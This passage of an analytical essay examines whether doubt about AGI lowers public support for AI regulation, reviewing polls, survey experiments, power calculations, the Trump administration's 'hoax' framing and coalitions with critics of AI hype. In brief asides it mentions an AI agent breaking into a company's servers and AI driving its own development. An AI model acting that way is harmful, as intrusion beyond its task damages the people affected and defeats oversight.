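The true figure usually lies well inside the limits, which describe extreme cases. In the German survey, about 30% of people disagreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% of the whole sample wanted legal requirements. By the same arithmetic, at least 67% of those who disagreed wanted legal requirements. The percentages in the Bayesian network imply that about 89% of them did.

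The limits are much tighter for distrust, because so many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. At least 81% of those who distrust them must have supported the standards. However, the toplines don't show how people like Joel answered. There may not have been any respondents who were both unconcerned and distrustful, because 25% and 74% add up to less than 100%.

Lack of concern is only a stand-in for doubt about AGI. An engineer may expect superintelligence within five years but be unconcerned because she thinks people will control it. A doubter may be very concerned because he fears that governments will let unreliable AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Treating unconcerned people as doubters, as the arithmetic does, would wrongly include the engineer and leave out the doubter.

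### Why a crosstab would not settle the question

Even if the missing crosstab showed that support for a pause was 10 points lower among doubters than among everyone else, doubt might have no effect on support. People's views on regulation could be shaping their beliefs about AGI, or some other trait could be influencing both (confounding).

Knowledge of AI is a likely confounder. Among high scorers on Bryson Gillette's test of AI knowledge, 71% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable, compared with 45% of low scorers. Low scorers were also more likely to think that something would prevent expert-level AI. So even if doubt had no effect, doubters as a group would want fewer restrictions, because more of them know little about AI.

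The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of knowledge. If doubters and other people with the same level of knowledge were equally likely to want expert-level AI held back, about 56% of doubters and just under 60% of the others across the whole sample would want this, a gap of roughly three points. Differences in knowledge could therefore explain part of a 10-point gap, but not most of it.

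Party is strongly linked to support for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's second survey of 2026, from June and July, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But party can confound the link between doubt about AGI and support for regulation only if it is related to both, and in Bryson Gillette's poll almost the same share of Democrats (17%) and Republicans (18%) thought something would prevent expert-level AI. Party would therefore distort a crosstab based on that question very little. It could distort one about superhuman AI slightly more, because 27% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought something would prevent that.

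Whether older people are more doubtful about advanced AI depends on how a poll words the question. Rethink Priorities found that older people were more doubtful that AI would surpass human intelligence. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 20% of people under 55 thought something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 9% of older people. Respondents may have counted government action as something that could prevent it, and younger people may have thought such action more likely. Adjusting for age could therefore make doubters look more supportive of regulation in one poll and less supportive in another.

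Distrust of companies can lead people both to doubt AGI and to want regulation, which could make doubters look more supportive of regulation than their doubt alone would make them. A general dislike of technology could have the same effect, if people who dislike machines also like to believe that machines will never match them. If doubt does reduce support, either attitude could hide that effect, and a crosstab might show no gap between doubters and other people.

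Lack of interest in AI probably has the opposite effect. In the German survey, support for legal requirements was 82% among people who had not recently seen or heard anything about AI in the media, and 92% among those who had. People who pay no attention to AI may also be quicker to say that AGI will never happen, because they have never thought about it.

Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, but they need to choose the right ones. If doubt about AGI lowers support for regulation, it presumably does so mainly by making people less afraid, so comparing doubters only with equally frightened believers would remove most of the effect. Something similar may have happened with trust in companies in the AIMS data. The link between trust and support for bans disappeared once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for perceived risk, and they suggest that trust may matter mostly because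 it changes how risky AI seems. A good analysis of the AIMS data would adjust for party, age and knowledge, and show the results with and without an adjustment for perceived risk.

Careless answers also make real links look weaker. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of only 0.64. Some people had changed their minds, but others had probably answered without much thought. If answers about AGI and about regulation were each this unstable, purely because of random error, a true correlation of 0.5 between the underlying opinions would appear as 0.32, and it might not be detectable in a small sample of doubters.

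## Whether changing expectations changes support

An experiment that changed what some people expect from AI would avoid most of these problems. Nobody appears to have published one on the belief that AGI is impossible. Menon and Zhang came closest by giving people different dates for the arrival of very capable AI, and support for government action hardly changed.

### Three dates for transformative AI

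In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided their 2,440 participants into four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different forecast of when this "transformative AI" would arrive (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast.

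Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, and more money for job retraining and AI research.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally increased neither worry about job loss nor support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory about how distance in time affects judgment. It suggests that shorter timelines should increase both, because a danger two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away and make people want the government to do more. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast,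 they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about losing work within the next decade, which is odd because a forecast for 2060, taken literally, gives no reason to worry about the next ten years.

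Menon and Zhang suspect, but did not test, that readers found the 2060 forecast more believable than the 2026 one. That would explain why the 2026 forecast had so little effect, since people who think a warning is absurd have no reason to worry more. Expert opinion may also be a weak way to persuade people about AI. It did worst of the arguments for AI risk tested in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. But believability does not explain why such a distant date made people worry about the near future. Perhaps they imagined a gradual process that would reach their own job long before 2060.

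The result for 2060 could also be due to chance. If none of the three forecasts had any effect, the probability that at least one would still produce a significant difference from the control group at the usual 5% level is up to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Even if the 2060 forecast did raise worry, the other two may have raised it almost as much and fallen just short of significance.

A simpler possible explanation for the policy result is that the forecasts barely changed what people expected. Readers predicted automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about it "stubborn". Suppose the 2026 forecast convinced one reader in ten, and each of those people became 30 percentage points more likely to support limits on automation. Support in the whole group would rise by only three points, despite the large effect on those who were convinced.

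The study is also limited evidence of how doubt affects support for AI safety regulation. Most of the policies would help workers adjust to AI without restricting it. Limits on automation come closer to safety regulation, but in this study they were a response to unemployment. The 2060 text resembles the long-timeline view, so comparing it with the 2026 text is a fair test of "far off" against "soon", but no participants read that transformative AI would never arrive or that companies were exaggerating. The study predates the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026. A forecast of human-level AI within two years probably seems less far-fetched now that OpenAI's president thinks his company has built it.

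### What a sample can detect

Each of Menon and Zhang's groups had about 610 people. Even if a text has no effect, two groups of that size will differ slightly by chance. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a yes-or-no question on which about half of people say yes, it is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 610) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call statistical power. At the 5% significance level, this requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points here. With groups of 610, researchers would miss a real 5-point effect more often than they would detect it. They can detect somewhat smaller effects by using answers on a scale instead of yes or no, or by adjusting for what they already know about each person, but small effects remain hard to detect.

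The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for 80% power. The second column applies to a divisive policy, such as a pause. The third applies to a popular one, such as independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans supported in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Fall in support | Starting from 50% | Starting from 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,350 | 2,280 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 860 |
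| 8 points | 600 | 360 |
| 10 points | 380 | 240 |

Detecting a fall in support from 86% to 83% would take nearly four times as many people per group as Menon and Zhang had. Their result makes it unlikely that reading a forecast has a very large effect on support for these policies, but it does not rule out effects of several percentage points.

### Optimistic and pessimistic politicians

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They registered their plan in advance and collected responses in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement.

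In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and combined both sets of predictions and promises. Participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

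Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. With 610 people per group, researchers would miss even a 6.7-point effect about 30% of the time.

None of the politicians predicted that AI would have little effect. The optimist and the pessimist both expected it to transform work but disagreed about whether that would be good. That disagreement was enough to produce a gap of about nine points, which fits the survey evidence that support for regulation depends more on expecting harm than on expecting powerful AI. But the politicians also made promises, and some people may have liked the promise to protect workers without believing the forecast of job losses.

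People responded most when a statement contradicted what they already thought. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among optimists. If beliefs about AGI work the same way, a text arguing that AGI is close should affect doubters most.

The optimistic statement made participants less keen on political intervention in general but, if anything, keener on regulation. When participants chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, such as stronger regulation or breaking them up, although these increases were close to what chance could produce.

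Opinions were also poor predictors of action. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI, but only about 3% did. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but reduced willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. If the four groups had shrunk equally, each would have had about 750 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 points between two groups. The researchers could easily have missed an effect that had faded by half. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had also won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, so participants had other major political news to think about.

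### Using AI instead of reading about it

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment on using AI for office work. The participants were 1,041 working-age adults in Britain with ChatGPT accounts. Everyone had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others to manage without it.

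People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to think that they would lose their job to technology. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they were more supportive of government training programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to benefit from AI still want help for those who lose out.

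The vast majority of the ChatGPT users rated it useful or very useful, so many of them probably finished the tasks with a higher opinion of AI. Yet they wanted fewer limits on it. This is a problem for the argument that doubt about AGI lowers support for regulation, because it suggests that impressing doubters can reduce their support.

The effect may be smaller than it looks. With about 520 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Smaller estimates tend to miss statistical significance in a study of that size, so the significant ones are too large on average. The sample also left out anyone who had refused to open a ChatGPT account, a group that may include some of the firmest doubters. And using an AI model to edit an email gives people little reason to worry about risks to humanity. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people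 expect from government?* (2025) notes that its results reflect the AI of mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI improves. In a smaller experiment, Manschein (2023) found that neither chatting freely with ChatGPT nor watching a video about it affected support for redistribution.

The policies researchers ask about may matter as much as the information they show people. Haslberger and colleagues cite a Spanish experiment by Aina Gallego and others, in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. If that pattern is general, Menon and Zhang's results on basic income and retraining are a poor guide to support for safety rules, and their result on limits to automation is a better one.

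### The missing experiment

Newer studies leave open whether changing people's expectations about AGI changes their support for regulation. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment in June that includes a measure of support for AI regulation. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos: one about how technology replaces workers, one about how it makes workers more productive, or one about an unrelated economic theorem. Neither of the first two concerns how capable AI will become. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (2026), the registration of a Japanese experiment, also concerns jobs rather than AGI.

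An experiment on doubt about AGI would need five groups. Four would each read a different short text about the future of AI, and a control group would read about something unrelated. The table shows each text's argument and its predicted effect on support for two very different rules, using the model based on *a* and *p*.

| Text | Main claim | Incident reporting | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
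| Never | AI will never match people at all intellectual work | Little change | Lower support |
| Far off | AI will match people, but not for decades | Little change | Slightly lower support |
| Hype | AI companies exaggerate what their products can do | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| Soon | AI will match people within a few years | Little change | Higher support |

The researchers could write all four texts without inventing anything, because real experts hold each of these views. Landgrebe and Smith could supply the argument for "never", and Hanna and Bender the one for "hype". Many readers would also learn something new from real forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are forecasters with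 outstanding records.

The texts should be equally long, and none should mention danger or regulation. Otherwise a text about AGI arriving soon might increase support for a ban by frightening readers rather than by changing their expectations. The "hype" text has to mention AI companies, so the other three should mention them too.

After reading, participants would give their views on four rules: incident reporting, independent testing, a pause and a ban on superintelligence. They would then answer the question about what AI will be able to do, with "never" and "I don't know" among the choices. That last question is essential because if the "never" text didn't change people's expectations, a lack of effect on their policy views wouldn't tell researchers whether doubt matters. Researchers should first test several versions on a small sample and keep the ones that change the most minds. Videos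 may work better than texts. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) found that a video about AI displacing workers sharply reduced the amount of AI that managers planned to adopt.

With 2,280 people in each of the five groups, the experiment would need 11,400 participants, almost exactly as many as Battiston and colleagues had. It could detect a 3-point fall in support for a rule that 86% of people favour, or a change of about 4 points for a rule that half the public favours. The sample would still be too small if the texts persuaded only a minority. If one reader in five stopped expecting AGI, and each of them became 15 points less likely to support a pause, support would fall by 3 points. Detecting that drop from a starting level of 50% would take about 4,350 people per group.

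The "hype" text is the hardest to study, because it could make people like Marta want fewer rules and people like Joel want stricter ones, with little change in the average. The researchers would have to ask people about their trust in AI companies before showing them a text, then compare the text's effect on trusting and distrustful people. This comparison requires a large sample. If half the sample is distrustful, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of the overall effect, so a study with 2,280 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more.

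A second survey a month or two later would show whether any change lasts. It should include as many of the original participants as possible, because a small sample would have too little statistical power to distinguish an effect that has shrunk from one that has disappeared.

### Would seeing AGI be different?

People who expect AGI soon may object that experiments like this only test how people respond to a few paragraphs of text. Someone can dismiss a forecast and still change their mind when software does their whole job. On this view, doubters will start to support regulation when they see AGI-like systems for themselves.

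Some evidence suggests that changing people's expectations of AI can change their support for regulation. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Massimo Anelli and others that showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Seeing AI do part of their own job can therefore influence people's views on regulation, although this may be because they worry about losing work rather than because their beliefs about AGI change.

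Longer arguments may also do more than short texts, even when people see no new technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about AI. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to come, and its starting median of 50% makes it very unlike most doubters. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments rather than from a wish to give the expected answer.

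In the British experiment, by contrast, people who used AI wanted fewer limits on it. The two sets of results are compatible if support for regulation depends on what people see AI do. A man who watches an agent finish his week's paperwork in an hour learns that it is capable, and he may simply be grateful. If he watches it break into a company's servers, he also learns that it is dangerous. Both demonstrations might convince him that AGI is possible, but only the second gives him an obvious reason to want safety rules.

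In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger describes a planned experiment that comes close to testing whether changing expectations changes support for regulation. It will include 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants will watch one video of expert predictions about AI's effects on the economy and another that simulates working with AI as a "coworker" or against it as a "competitor". Both videos come in positive and negative versions, so the design can separate the effect of a demonstration from the effect of its tone. The experiment will measure support for social policies, but it could easily include questions about AI testing rules and a pause in AI development.

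Real events are more vivid than videos, but their effects are harder to isolate. Further rounds of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey could show whether opinion has changed since July, but not easily why. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban. If support for a ban rose that week, the cause could have been the model, the politicians or the news coverage of both.

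## The claim that AGI is hype as an argument against regulation

Doubt about AGI can also weaken regulation by convincing the officials who write the rules, even if it changes no voter's mind. In August 2025, two White House advisers said predictions of imminent AGI had turned out to be wrong. The Trump administration still opposes most binding AI rules, but its leading figures now rarely cite doubt about AGI as a reason.

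### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs:

1. AGI is not coming, or at least not for a very long time.
2. AI safety rules exist to prevent harm from AGI.
3. So the rules would prevent no harm.
4. The rules have costs, such as paperwork and delayed products.
5. So governments should not adopt them.

In the model of support, *a* + *p* · *b*, premise 1 sets *p*, the chance of AGI, at or near zero. Premises 2 and 4 together make *a*, the rule's value without AGI, negative. If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows.

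Premise 2 is false for near-term oversight. Suppose a reporting law costs AI companies $20 million a year and, by spreading warnings faster, prevents one $100 million break-in every two years. The law's net benefit is then $30 million a year, even if AGI never arrives. An opponent could reply that companies already warn each other, so the law would prevent nothing. That may be true, but the objection doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible.

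The argument does work against rules that depend on AGI, such as a ban on superintelligence and most versions of a pause. But premise 1 then has to be very strong, because a person who fears extinction may support a pause over a 2% chance. "AGI is not imminent" is a much weaker claim than "AGI will never exist". The argument can also justify removing the AGI-dependent parts of a mixed bill while keeping the rest.

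A more careful version of the argument applies to milder rules too. Legislators who overestimate the chance of AGI may make every rule too strict, for instance by requiring six months of testing when six weeks would be enough. A doubter could reasonably ask for shorter tests on those grounds, but not for an end to testing.

### An early warning

In 2018, the idea that people might use doubt about superintelligence to block regulation was mostly speculative. Seth Baum announced a paper on it, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, in the *October Newsletter* of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group. The paper distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation.

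Baum's main precedent was the tobacco industry's response to research in the 1950s that linked smoking to cancer. The companies only had to persuade people that the science was unsettled and that the government should therefore wait, rather than prove that cigarettes were safe. Industries and ideological opponents of regulation later used the same strategy against limits on the pollution that causes acid rain and global warming.

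Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding after making inflated promises. A few technology executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, had voiced doubts that suited their companies' interests. But in a survey of 45 AGI projects, only two dismissed concerns about AGI's risks.

Baum expected politicising the doubt to work unusually well if anyone tried it. Many of the experts best placed to settle the question work for companies that regulation could hurt, and some of those companies also run the platforms where people get their news. The uncertainty might also last until superintelligence exists, and regulation could be too late by then.

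### "Effectively proven wrong"

White House advisers took up the argument after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 caused widespread disappointment. On 9 August David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

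Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, reprinted Sacks's reasons with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks said the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models got similar test scores, their makers kept overtaking each other, and different models were becoming good at different things. People still had to set the models' goals and check their output. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

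Sacks gave evidence for his argument, praised AI's progress, and warned that the situation could change. But most of his evidence counts only against the prediction that one company would get far ahead of the others. Five companies could reach AGI within months of each other, and competition might make that more dangerous if it led them to cut testing short.

Krishnan's claim was weaker, because one disappointing release is a reason to move a forecast back a little, but nothing in August 2025 could disprove a forecast for 2027. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI. Two months after that, METR attributed most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI, an early form of the self-improvement that Sacks thought had failed to appear. Sacks still seems right that several companies would stay close to the front.

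Some AI executives also began to talk about AGI more cautiously. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August was saying the term was not useful. This probably made the advisers' claims easier to believe. However, calling the term not useful is different from saying that AI would stop improving.

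Doubt about AGI cannot have been the original reason for the administration's policy. Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and the plan already aimed at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The disappointment over GPT-5 may have reassured officials, but they had already chosen their policy.

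Sacks also had other arguments from the start. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) reposts a 2025 conversation in which he discussed competition with China, regulation and "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to build things without asking permission first. The hosts, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, run a venture capital firm that invests in AI. None of these arguments requires AGI to be impossible or even far off.

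### From hype to hoax

Over the following year, Sacks's public case relied less on AGI being far away. In November 2025 he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. That warning makes most sense if AI is going to be very powerful.

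The dispute intensified in September 2026. Bode recounts with some scorn how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old, resigned from Anthropic after four months and called AI an existential risk. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed but added that slowing did not mean stopping.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." But he did not tell Amodei and Altman that what they feared was impossible. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote him as saying that he would support the companies' decision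 to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they insisted on regulation instead, he would see it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Vice President JD Vance similarly said that a company building "Frankenstein" should stop, not ask the government for rules.

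In 2025, Sacks argued against the fears by saying the dangerous models were not coming. In 2026, he accepted that they might already exist and said the companies should deal with them. The new argument also has a weakness. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is the usual reason for a rule that binds all of them.

Trump went further than his advisers. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Shalev, 2026, *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*). He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*) and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

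Trump seems to expect very powerful AI and to deny that it is dangerous, which sounds like the hype view but is nearly the opposite. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order he signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order tells the executive branch to use the new term because it better captures the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". Hendrix reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk quickly adopted it. Trump has also said that the race for superintelligence will probably have no second place.

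In the model, calling AGI hype lowers *p*. Calling the danger a hoax doesn't change *p* but lowers *b*, the value that AGI's arrival would add to a rule. Both claims lead to a vote against a pause, but they don't fit together well, because anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to care who wins the race to build it.

Some commentators still argue against regulation on the grounds that AGI is hype. Welborn (2026) posted *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* on the conservative site HotAir in October. Senior officials have largely replaced this argument with ones about China, innovation and the companies' own responsibility.

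The administration has accepted some oversight, as long as it is voluntary. *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (Transformer) describes a Trump order that set up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised alarmism but said that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). *Existential threat divides White House* (Raw Story, 2026) describes a split within the administration over whether to rein AI in.

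Premise 2 fails for near-term oversight such as testing and incident warnings. An administration whose president calls AI takeover a hoax can still see some use in these measures. It disagrees with supporters of regulation largely about whether the law should require them.

### Is this the tobacco strategy again?

Baum's comparison only partly fits the events of 2026. The tobacco companies denied that their own products were dangerous. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI was advancing too fast for safety, and Musk agreed with them. The loudest denials came from the government.

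Trump asked whether the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he took their calls for it as a sign of bad faith. Baum had considered whether AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. One way to check is to look at what the companies lobby for. A company that only wants to look responsible should prefer voluntary promises, and one that wants to shut out competitors should prefer rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Strict liability for a company's own accidents would serve neither purpose.

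Hardware companies may come closer to the tobacco pattern. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, contrasts AI developers that call for a slowdown with hardware companies that publicly dispute the risks. A slowdown would presumably reduce their sales. But Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, the best-known of these companies, had declared that AGI was already here, which contradicts the claim that it is impossible.

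A more basic objection to the comparison is that much doubt about AGI is sincere. Hubert Dreyfus was criticising the ambitions of AI researchers in 1965, when there was hardly an AI industry to protect. Many of the experts Field surveyed, most of them academics, thought AGI too far away to worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, argued that AI would be disruptive "superintelligence or no" but was developing more gradually than many people believed. It noted that humans still played a central role in the most impressive examples. That point is weaker now, since Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, but it was reasonable in 2023. Many people who doubt AGI also want stricter rules for AI.

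The evidence is also different. Researchers could measure lung cancer in smokers, and climate scientists can rely on well-understood physics, but nobody can measure the effects of a superintelligence that does not exist. Experts have also not reached a consensus on AGI that anyone could deny, so opponents of AI regulation can cite existing doubts, whereas tobacco companies had to pay to create them.

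Baum accepted much of this. The 2018 paper takes no side on whether the sceptics are right, and it warns that other people can use honest doubts dishonestly. A speaker's sincerity is therefore hard to judge from the doubt alone, and whether they apply it evenly is a better sign. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate should discount promises of cures and economic growth as well as warnings of disaster. If they dismiss only the warnings, they probably decided beforehand that there should be no rules.

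### Has it persuaded the public?

Most Americans do not seem to think the danger is a hoax. In one of several polls that Hashim and colleagues collected from around the time of Trump's posts, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another, 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Sixty percent also wanted to slow AI down to make sure it is safe, even if that let China get ahead, so the argument from competition has not persuaded a majority either.

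Hashim and colleagues strongly oppose Trump's policy and may have picked polls that make it look unpopular. "At least a moderate risk" is also fairly easy to agree with. Far fewer Americans agreed with YouGov's stronger statement that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Even so, these results would be surprising if most people thought the warnings were marketing.

Sixty percent believe AI executives about the dangers, even though most Americans told Quinnipiac that they distrust the leaders of AI companies. This may be because people often discount a salesman's praise for a product but still believe his warnings about it. That makes it harder to present the warnings as a sales pitch, and even some doubters no longer do so. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the insiders who warn of doom sincerely believe it and are not just marketing, though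 he sees no reason for anyone else to believe them.

None of this measures how many people have changed their minds because of the hype argument. A single poll can show that 60% of voters believe the executives, but not how many would believe them if nobody had called the warnings hype. Politico also published the poll on the risk to humanity two days after Trump's posts, so many of the interviews probably took place before them. In that poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. If Trump's message is persuading his own supporters, later polls should show a gap between the two groups.

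Republicans are less supportive of AI regulation than Democrats, but this is poor evidence that the hoax message works. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that gap well before the posts, and Republicans were more sceptical of regulation in general long before the debate about AGI.

Some Republican candidates apparently doubted that the message would help them. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Susan Collins, who was in a close race, called for balancing AI's promise against its risks, and that Senate candidate Mike Rogers said "we must slow down development of AI". When Sacks talks of a billion-dollar campaign, he also assumes that the public dislikes AI and needs an explanation for it.

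However, opponents of regulation may not need to persuade the public. In September, AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters, roughly level with crime. As long as few people base their vote on AI, officials who think the danger is a hoax can act on that belief even if most of the country disagrees.

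## Coalitions between people who expect AGI and people who do not

Some supporters of regulation, like some of its opponents, call AGI hype. Some of the researchers who have criticised AI hype the longest want stricter rules, and they sometimes campaign for the same laws as people who expect AGI soon and fear it. In 2025 an alliance of this kind helped win a US Senate vote by 99 to 1. Such alliances are harder to hold together when the task is to write a new law.

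### Why critics of hype want stricter rules

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause collected more than 2,000 signatures within three days, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, refused to join them. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and pointed to harms they considered already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power.

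They still wanted regulation. Their proposals would require companies to make clear when media are synthetic, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and be accountable for what the models produce. In the model of support, *a* + *p* · *b*, they had a large *a* and treated *p* as negligible.

These critics think exaggeration itself harms consumers. Gebru and colleagues argue that inflated language about AI leads people to trust chatbots uncritically, which is roughly what happened at Joel's hospital. They also think that talk of machines with minds of their own shifts responsibility away from the companies. If people say that an AI agent "decided" to break into a server, they may forget to ask who built and released it.

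*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, adds arguments about market power and labour. The promise of AGI keeps investors paying for more data and computing power, which strengthens the few companies that already control both. That promise can also be used to excuse almost any harm. The report cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people will not cooperate to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the better bet.

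The institute objects that predictions of AGI reduce workers to bystanders. Nurses, for example, have pushed for a say in how hospitals use AI, because they see what goes wrong on the ward. But there seems to be little point in asking them if a machine will soon do every job.

These arguments would partly hold even if the critics were wrong about the hype. People would have less reason to distrust a chatbot that was as good as a doctor, but its owner would have far more market power than a company selling a mediocre one.

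### The distraction argument

Many critics of hype also claim that talk of AGI diverts attention and regulation from present harms. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Hanna and Bender wrote that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint that year, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a milder position, warning that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems but accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

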